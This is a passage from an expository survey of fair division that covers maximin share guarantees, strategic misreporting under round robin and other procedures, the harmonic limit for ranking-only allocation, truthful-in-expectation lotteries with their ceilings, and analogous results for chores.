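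Agents also often know more than the worst-case standard assumes. Siblings dividing an estate, for example, usually have a fair idea of each other's tastes. Ikeda makes a similar objection about elections in *Worst-case Strategy-proofness* (2026), since voters learn a good deal about the other votes from opinion polls. The Borda rule, which gives candidates points based on their position in each voter's ranking, passes tests that assume voters know nothing about each other, although researchers widely regard it as easy to manipulate.

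The self-maximizing condition is much harder to satisfy with indivisible goods and no lotteries. The proportional share fails it with three or more agents, and so does every fixed fraction of the MMS.

A share contract also gives agents a reason to report truthfully before the allocator has chosen an algorithm. He can collect the reports and then decide how to divide the goods, whereas a truthful procedure requires him to fix the algorithm first. He may aim for a high total value or run a lottery that gives everyone a fair chance. Babaioff and Feige imagine a health organization that must give each member a minimum level of care and sells additional services for revenue. A large share also makes manipulation less attractive, because an agent has less to gain from a lie and more to lose.

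But this freedom discourages lying only while agents are unsure what the allocator will do. If he publishes his algorithm, or uses the same one every year, even a cautious agent may have a reason to lie. Suppose he promises each of two agents the value of her second-best good, which is a self-maximizing share, and announces this rule for dividing four goods. If agent 1's best good makes up more than half her reported total, she takes one good and agent 2 gets the rest. Otherwise the two take turns picking, and agent 1 goes first. In either case, both agents get at least the value he promised.

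Under the published rule, if agent 1 values the goods at 10, 3, 2 and 1 and reports this truthfully, she gets only the good worth 10. If she reports 5, 3, 2 and 1, she picks twice and gets at least 10 + 2 = 12, whatever agent 2 reports. The share guarantees her 3 under either report, so it gives her no reason to lie, but the published rule gives her one even if she considers only the worst case.

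### Testing a published procedure

An allocator who wants to publish his procedure therefore has to examine the incentives of the procedure itself. Several researchers have proposed conditions weaker than full truthfulness.

Troyan and Morrill (2020), in *Obvious manipulations*, call a profitable lie obvious if its worst outcome is better than the worst outcome of telling the truth, or if its best outcome is better than the best outcome of telling the truth. They prove that a cognitively limited agent can recognize exactly these lies as profitable. *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism* (2022) describes this agent as unable to reason through the possible outcomes case by case.

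Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025), in *It's Not All Black and White*, consider agents who avoid every risk and so lie only if the lie is sometimes better than the truth and never worse. The idea comes from *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021), which gives a procedure in which a misreport either leaves the agent with exactly her proportional share or may leave her with less. Ikeda's condition, worst-case strategy-proofness, concerns an agent who expects her worst outcome and knows which reports by the others would produce it.

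| Condition on a procedure | What it requires | Round robin with two agents and four goods |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | No lie beats the truth against any reports by the others | Fails |
| Worst-case strategy-proofness | No lie beats the truth against the reports that are worst for a truthful agent | Fails |
| Risk-avoiding truthfulness | No lie is sometimes better than the truth and never worse | Passes |
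| Non-obvious manipulability | No lie has a better worst case or a better best case than the truth | Passes |

In the opening example, agent 1's worst outcome is 11 if she tells the truth and 10 if she ranks b first, and her best outcome is 19 either way, so the lie is not an obvious manipulation. Psomas and Verma prove that round robin has no obvious manipulations for any number of agents and goods. No lie improves the worst case, because a picker can do no better than the truth against agents who share her ranking. An honest agent does best when the others rank the goods in the opposite order, because she then gets all her favourites.

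The lie is also risky, since agent 1 loses a value of 9 if agent 2 ranks the goods a, c, b, d. Hartman and colleagues prove that no lie in round robin is both safe and profitable when there are at most twice as many goods as agents. But if there are more goods than agents, knowing one other agent's report can be enough to make a lie safe and profitable. Suppose agent 1 values two goods equally and the rest at nothing, and knows that agent 2 wants one of the two and has no use for the other. She loses nothing by taking the contested good first, and she may later get both. This argument relies on the tie between the two goods, and Hartman and colleagues leave open how much an agent must know when nobody has ties.

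They also design a procedure in which an agent could lie safely only if she knew every other report. Any change in her report might move her from the most favoured place to the least favoured, depending on digits in somebody else's report. The procedure is too slow for large problems. An allocator who has not yet chosen his algorithm creates a similar uncertainty with much less effort.

Round robin fails Ikeda's condition because of the same report that made agent 1's lie profitable. When agent 2 ranks the goods b, c, d, a, agent 1 gets 19 by lying and 11 by telling the truth, which is the least she can get if she is truthful. So an agent who expects the worst can still gain by lying if she knows which report would cause it. A self-maximizing share assumes that she doesn't know this.

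A self-maximizing share also doesn't take the best case into account. Ortega and Segal-Halevi show that cut-and-choose for a cake is obviously manipulable, because a cutter who divides it unevenly could get more than half of its value to her. The same is true with indivisible goods. In the six-good example, the cutter gets exactly 15 from her even split but could get 29 from an uneven one. An optimist therefore still has a reason to lie under cut-and-choose, even though it guarantees the full MMS, which is a self-maximizing share.

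Other popular procedures also give cautious agents a reason to lie. Psomas and Verma consider an allocator who maximizes the product of the agents' values, a common compromise between fairness and a high total. With three agents and four goods, an agent who truly values the goods at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9 may get as little as 2. If she reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, she always gets at least 2.9 by her true values. As under the proportional share, she improves her guarantee by making her values look more equal than they are. If the allocator instead promises a self-maximizing share and does not say how he will choose among the acceptable allocations, she cannot count on that lie to protect her.

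## How much fairness is possible when only rankings are reported?

An allocator who wants to publish his procedure can leave agents fewer ways to lie by asking them only to rank the goods. An agent can still misreport the order, but she cannot exaggerate how much she wants a particular good. But the allocator then knows less about what each agent needs. Even if everyone is honest, the fraction of the maximin share (MMS) that he can guarantee from rankings alone shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows.

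### The harmonic limit

Amanatidis and colleagues prove that no ranking-only algorithm can guarantee each of n agents more than 1/Hₙ of her MMS for every number of goods, where

Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

is the n-th harmonic number. It grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of n. The limit is 2/3 for two agents, about 34 per cent for ten and 19 per cent for a hundred.

The idea of the proof already shows with three agents who rank six goods in the same order. Any of them might value the top three goods equally and the rest at nothing, and would then need one of those three to get anything at all. The allocator therefore has to give each agent exactly one of the top three. Call the agents 1, 2 and 3 according to which of these goods they get. For all the allocator knows, their values are these:

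| Agent | Values of the six goods | MMS | Goods needed for the full MMS | Goods needed for more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Agent 2 does not have the best good and agent 3 has neither of the best two, so every good they can get is worth 1 to them. Giving everyone more than half her MMS would take seven goods, and there are only six. For three agents the limit is therefore 1/2, slightly below 1/H₃ = 6/11.

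With n agents and m goods, the agent in place i may value the i − 1 goods she missed very highly and all the others equally. Her MMS is then worth about 1/(n − i + 1) of the other m − i + 1 goods. When m is large, giving every agent her full MMS would take about m × Hₙ goods. Only m are available, so the allocator can promise each agent at most 1/Hₙ of her MMS.

An allocator who knew the numbers in the table could ensure that everyone gets at least her MMS by giving the best good to agent 2, the second-best to agent 3 and the other four to agent 1.

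### Why a longer list escapes the limit

The harmonic limit applies to every ordinal maximin share whose list contains a single partition, because a picking order can achieve such a share using only rankings. For two agents, the best such share comes from repeating the order 1, 2, 2 until the goods run out. Amanatidis and colleagues prove that this order guarantees each agent 2/3 of their MMS, which equals 1/H₂.

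Shares based on longer lists of partitions avoid this limit because an agent's reported values determine which partition is used. The three agents in the table have the same ranking, and the nested share gives each of them her full MMS, but from different partitions. Agent 1 uses (1,6), (2,5), (3,4), agent 2 uses (1), (2,3), (4,5,6), and agent 3 uses (1), (2), (3,4,5,6). The nested share stays above 2/3 of the MMS for any number of agents, while the best single-partition share falls towards zero as the number of agents grows. To guarantee the nested share, the allocator has to use the agents' reported values when dividing the goods, so agents can misreport their values as well as their rankings.

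### Truthful on average

Agents can still profit from false rankings, as in round robin, and deterministic procedures that rule this out guarantee very little. Researchers have therefore turned to lotteries, with a weaker requirement. A randomized mechanism is truthful in expectation (TIE) if, for every agent i with true valuation vᵢ, every false report vᵢ′ and every fixed set of reports v₋ᵢ by the others,

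E[vᵢ(Xᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[vᵢ(Xᵢ(vᵢ′, v₋ᵢ))]

where Xᵢ is the random bundle she receives. The average covers only the mechanism's own random choices, so she needs no beliefs about what the others will report. She does have to care about her average outcome, because a lie may still help her in a particular draw. The fairness promise is stricter and must hold in every allocation that the lottery can produce.

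With additive values, an agent's expected value depends only on her probability of getting each good. Two lotteries with the same probabilities therefore have the same expected value for her, even if one sometimes leaves her with nothing. A designer can first choose probabilities that make truthful reporting optimal, then look for a lottery that has those probabilities and no bad outcomes.

The simplest choice gives every agent each good with probability 1/n, whatever anyone reports, so nobody can gain by lying. But Babaioff and colleagues prove that no lottery with these probabilities can guarantee more than 1/n of the MMS. Suppose there are two large goods and three small ones. Agent 1 values each large good at 3 and each small good at 1, while agents 2 and 3 value only the small goods, at 1 each. Agent 1 has an MMS of 3. She receives 2/3 of a large good on average, so in some draws she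 gets neither. Agents 2 and 3 each need a small good, which leaves her at most one, worth a third of her MMS.

### One lottery from n picking orders

A better guarantee requires probabilities that depend on agents' preferences. Babaioff and colleagues derive these probabilities from the serial procedure, in which each agent in turn picks one good, except the last, who gets everything that remains. The mechanism starts with a fixed order of the agents and considers all n cyclic shifts of it. With three agents, these are 1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, and then 3, 1, 2. Choosing a shift at random and running the serial procedure is truthful because an honest ranking is best for an agent in every shift.

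Suppose agent 1 ranks the goods A, B, C, D, E, F, while agents 2 and 3 both rank them B, C, D, E, F, A.

| Order | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A | B | C, D, E, F |
| 2, 3, 1 | A, D, E, F | B | C |
| 3, 1, 2 | A | C, D, E, F | B |

Agent 1 always gets A. Agent 2 gets B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, agent 3 has the reverse, and all three get each of D, E and F with probability 1/3. The mechanism has to preserve this fractional allocation.

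Averaged over the n shifts, each agent receives at least her proportional share. When she picks in place k, she gets a good worth at least as much as her k-th best, so her picks in the first n − 1 places are together worth at least her top n − 1 goods. In the shift where she comes last, she gets all but n − 1 of the goods, and those she misses are worth at most her top n − 1. Her total over the n shifts is therefore at least the value of all the goods.

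The individual outcomes are poor, though, because one agent always gets a single good while another takes what is left. The mechanism therefore keeps each agent's pick in each shift, including one pick for the last agent, and divides the other goods (D, E and F in the example) again.

When an agent picks in place i, only i − 1 goods have been taken, and the remaining goods are worth at least n − i + 1 times her MMS. Her pick is the best of the n − i + 1 goods that she and the later agents pick. If she also got a fraction 1/(n − i + 1) of each good left after the picks, she would have at least her MMS. Across all agents, these fractions add up to Hₙ, which is more than one, so the mechanism divides each of them by Hₙ. The harmonic number appears here, as in the limit, because an agent who picks late may need a large part of what is left.

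With three agents, the first picker gets 2/11 of each remaining good, the second gets 3/11 and the third gets 6/11. Each agent takes each place once across the three shifts, so her fractions of D add up to 2/11 + 3/11 + 6/11 = 1. In the original lottery she got D in exactly one of the three shifts, so her probability of getting D is still 1/3.

When rankings differ more, the shifts can leave different goods unpicked, and the fractions no longer match the original probabilities without adjustment. A good may be left unpicked in one shift but picked in the shift where agent i comes last. The mechanism then sets agent i's fraction of that good to zero and fills the gaps so that all the totals are correct. This affects at most n − i goods for an agent in place i, because the first i agents to pick in one shift are also the last i to pick in the shift where she comes last, and every good they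 pick in the first shift is also picked in the second.

The last step uses a known rounding method to replace each shift's fractional allocation with a lottery over allocations of whole goods. In every outcome, each agent loses at most the value of one good of which she held only a fraction. Her own pick is worth at least as much as that good, so it makes up for any loss.

These losses account for the exact guarantee, ρ = 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2). Suppose an agent picks her r-th best good and it is worth less than ρ times her MMS, since otherwise it is enough alone. The goods from rank r down are worth at least n − r + 1 times her MMS. At most 2n − 2r + 1 of them are picks or goods that the repair denies her, and each of these is worth less than ρ times her MMS. She holds at least a fraction 1/((n − r + 1)Hₙ) of all the others. Measured in units of her MMS, her bundle is therefore worth at least

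[(n − r + 1) − (2n − 2r + 1)ρ] / [(n − r + 1)Hₙ]

This is lowest when r = 1, where it equals ρ.

The guarantee is about 21 per cent of the MMS for ten agents and 14 per cent for a hundred, not far below the harmonic limits of 34 and 19 per cent. The best ranking-only algorithm known before this mechanism, by Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah, guaranteed 1/(2Hₙ) of the MMS and was not truthful. The new lottery needs at most n × m different allocations, so the allocator can publish them all and let agents check their probabilities before the draw.

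### What reported values add

To get past the harmonic limit, a mechanism has to use agents' numerical values for the goods. This gives agents no reason to lie if the values they report don't affect their probability of getting each good. Suppose two agents rank four goods alike, and a coin toss decides who gets which of two bundles, so each agent gets every good with probability 1/2. If both value the goods at 3, 1, 1 and 1, the mechanism can separate the best good from the other three. If both value the goods equally, it can bundle the top-ranked good with the bottom-ranked one, and the middle two together. Both agents get their full MMS in each case. Misreporting these values can change the bundles, but an agent's expected value is always half her total, so she can't raise it by lying.

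Babaioff and colleagues use this freedom to guarantee two agents 2/3 of their MMS. If the agents have different favourites, each keeps her own and a coin toss determines who gets which half of the rest. If they have the same favourite, each agent reports whether that item is worth at least 2/3 of her MMS, and one of them may also have to report a number. The mechanism uses these reports to form two bundles that both agents find good enough, then assigns them by a coin toss.

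For larger groups, they conjectured that some TIE mechanism guarantees a constant fraction, one that does not shrink with the number of agents. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, prove it with a fraction of 1/6. In their mechanism, each agent's report nominates her n − 1 best goods. Agent i then gets good g with probability

1/n + (1/n if she nominates g) − (number of other agents who nominate g) / (n(n − 1))

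When an agent nominates a good, the agent gains 1/n of it, taken in equal parts from the other n − 1 agents. The probabilities for each good therefore still add up to 1, and they depend only on rankings.

An agent can't change how much the others' nominations reduce the average value of her bundle. Each of her own nominations raises her probability of getting that good by exactly 1/n, even if everybody else nominates it too, so she does best to nominate the n − 1 goods she values most. Suppose three agents divide five goods that agent 1 values at 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1. Agent 2 nominates the first and third, and agent 3 the first and fourth. If agent 1 truthfully nominates the first and second, her bundle is worth 9.17 on average. If she avoids the first good because the others want it, and nominates the second and third instead, her average falls to 7.5.

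The mechanism uses the numbers when it turns these probabilities into allocations. A good is "high" for an agent if it is worth at least 1/6 of her truncated proportional share (TPS). Her TPS is never below her MMS, so one high good is enough to fulfil the promise. The mechanism first hands out high goods by a random matching. Agents who don't get one receive fractions of many low goods, which a rounding step turns into whole goods. The matching must also limit how many agents are left to compensate at once and how many of the goods that can compensate them are used up.

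With fewer than 32 agents, the ranking-only mechanism has the higher guarantee, because 1/(Hₙ₋₁ + 2) exceeds 1/6. With 227 or more, 1/6 is more than any ranking-only algorithm can guarantee, truthful or not. Both mechanisms protect agents who care about their average outcome. But a fixed fraction of the MMS is not a self-maximizing guarantee, so an agent who cares about her worst bundle may still want to misreport her numbers.

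### Ceilings for every truthful lottery

When truthfulness is not required, the best achievable fraction of the MMS approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. Babaioff and Frosh show that no TIE mechanism can guarantee more than 2/3 of the MMS for two agents, 6/7 for three, or 9/10 for any larger number, regardless of how much information it collects or how it randomizes.

For two agents, the proof compares three valuations of four goods:

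| Valuation | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | MMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R | 2.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a TIE mechanism guarantees more than 70 per cent of the MMS, so that every bundle must have a reported value above 2.1.

If one agent reports P and the other Q, each must get the good she values at 3. Either could report R instead and be sure of that same good plus at least one of goods 3 and 4, because no single good satisfies an agent who reports R. That is worth at least 4 to her, so reporting truthfully must also give her at least 4 on average. The two agents can get at most 8 between them, so each gets exactly 4.

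An agent with valuation P therefore can't gain by reporting R against Q, so any agent who makes that report gets good 2 and, on average, only one of the two small goods. This is worth 3 to her if R is her true valuation. If both agents report Q, one gets good 1 alone and the other gets the remaining three goods. At least one agent has at most an even chance of getting good 1 alone. If her true valuation is R, reporting Q gives her an average of at least (2.1 + 4)/2 = 3.05, more than the 3 she gets by reporting R, so the mechanism is not truthful. Replacing 2.1 with numbers closer to 2 lowers the upper bound to 2/3, which the two-agent mechanism achieves.

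For three agents, a similar chain of reports over nine goods gives 6/7, while 11/12 is possible when nobody lies. The bound of 9/10 needs just two valuations, shown here for three agents and eight goods:

| Report | Values of the eight goods | MMS |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7, 6, 5.9, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 9.9 |
| False | 7, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 9 |

Suppose a TIE mechanism guarantees more than 10/11 of the MMS. An agent with the true report must then get more than 9, and one with the false report must get at least 9. If all three agents tell the truth, the goods are worth 29.9 in total, so at least one agent expects at most 29.9/3, or about 9.97.

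If she sends the false report while the others stay honest, only two bundles, 7+1+1 and 3+3+3, meet her reported requirement and are truly worth less than 10 to her. Neither leaves enough for the others. If she gets 7+1+1, the goods worth 6 and 5.9 would each need to be paired with two of the goods worth 3, but there are only three of these. If she gets 3+3+3, one of the other agents must get two of the three large goods, and the other gets at most 7+1+1 = 9. The mechanism therefore has to give her a bundle truly worth at least 10, which is more than she could expect from reporting truthfully. Replacing 5.9 with numbers closer to 6 lowers the ceiling to 9/10. Babaioff and Frosh add one large good for each additional agent.

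The false report puts the goods in the same order as the true one, so the ceiling holds even if all the agents share one strict ranking, everybody knows it, and the mechanism rejects any report that contradicts it. (The equal values need tiny adjustments to make the ranking strict.) The agent can still lie about the gaps between the goods' values. The allocator can prevent such lies by ignoring the numbers, but that discards information needed for a large guarantee. The harmonic limit then applies, even when all the agents share one ranking.

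The construction uses only n + 5 goods. With so few goods, an allocation that gives everyone her full MMS always exists, so the whole loss comes from incentives.

The same lie would be a mistake under an MMS contract, where the agent knows nothing about the others, because it would make the bundle 3+3+3 acceptable and lower her guarantee from 9.9 to 9. The lie helps her under the mechanism only because the others' reports rule that bundle out.

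| Agents | Limit for rankings alone | Ranking-only TIE mechanism | Best known TIE guarantee | Ceiling for any TIE mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 34% | 21% | 21% | 90% |
| 100 | 19% | 14% | 17% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 11% | 17% | 90% |

The gap between the last two columns is wide, and nobody knows where in it the best possible guarantee lies. An allocator who tolerates small gains from lying might do better than the ceiling. To guarantee 95 per cent of the MMS, the allocator would have to accept that some agent can gain by a factor of at least about 1/(19n), which is only 0.05 per cent with a hundred agents. Babaioff and Frosh prove that tolerating this much gain is necessary, but not that it is sufficient.

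### Chores

Babaioff and Frosh credit their results to the AI model GPT Astra 6.2, which adapted other researchers' constructions for chores. A chore is an item that burdens the agent who receives it, such as a night shift. With chores, an agent's MMS is the smallest burden she can secure by splitting them into n bundles and receiving the worst one. A procedure does well if it keeps every agent's burden close to her MMS.

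Rankings allow much stronger guarantees for chores. No chore can cost an agent more than her MMS, because some bundle must contain it, and all the chores together cost at most n times her MMS. In round robin, an agent's costliest chore therefore costs at most her MMS. Each later chore she receives costs no more than the average of the n chores ending with it in her ranking from most to least costly. Her total cost is therefore at most 2 − 1/n times her MMS, however many agents there are.

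Aziz, Li and Wu lower this to 5/3 with a better picking order in *Approximate and Strategyproof Maximin Share Allocation of Chores with Ordinal Preferences*. With the chores listed from heaviest to lightest, the pattern for four agents is 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, repeated until the chores run out. Agent 1 gets the heaviest chore but only one chore in every six. The heaviest chore weighs at most her MMS, and her other chores together weigh at most a sixth of the total, which is at most 4/6 of her MMS, so her whole bundle weighs at most 5/3 of her MMS. Agents 3 and 4 take two chores in every six but start with lighter ones. When agents pick for themselves, they choose the chores they mind least, so the allocator runs the sequence backwards, as Feige and Huang explain for their own picking orders.

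The same method achieves 4/3 for two agents and 7/5 for three, and no deterministic ranking-only algorithm can do better. *Strategyproof and Approximately Maxmin Fair Share Allocation of Chores* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives a short proof of the two-agent limit, using four chores that both agents rank in the same order. If one agent gets three chores, all four may cost her 1 each, so her burden is 3 and her MMS is 2. If each agent gets two, the agent with the heaviest chore may have costs of 3, 1, 1 and 1, so her burden is 4 and her MMS is 3.

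Feige and Huang's picking orders later lowered the general bound to 8/5, while the best bound for algorithms that know the exact costs is 13/11, according to *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026). One fixed picking order can therefore keep every agent's burden within a constant factor of the MMS, which no single order can do for goods.

Truthful lotteries are also easier for chores than for goods. Giving every agent each item with probability 1/n secures only 1/n of the MMS for goods. For chores, Lin and colleagues use the same probabilities in a lottery where no agent's burden exceeds 2 − 1/n times her MMS. They cut each agent's ranking into blocks of n chores and arrange the lottery so that she always gets exactly one chore from each of her blocks.

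To get a factor clearly below 2 for any number of agents, Lin and colleagues also use the reported costs. An agent with a few very heavy chores sometimes avoids all of them and takes more of the light ones, and sometimes does the reverse, but her overall probability of getting each chore stays at 1/n. This keeps each agent's burden within 1.97 times the MMS, and a refinement lowers the factor to 15/8. For two agents, a separate mechanism achieves 4/3, and they prove that no TIE mechanism can do better. For three agents, the best factor is between 8/7 and 3/2.
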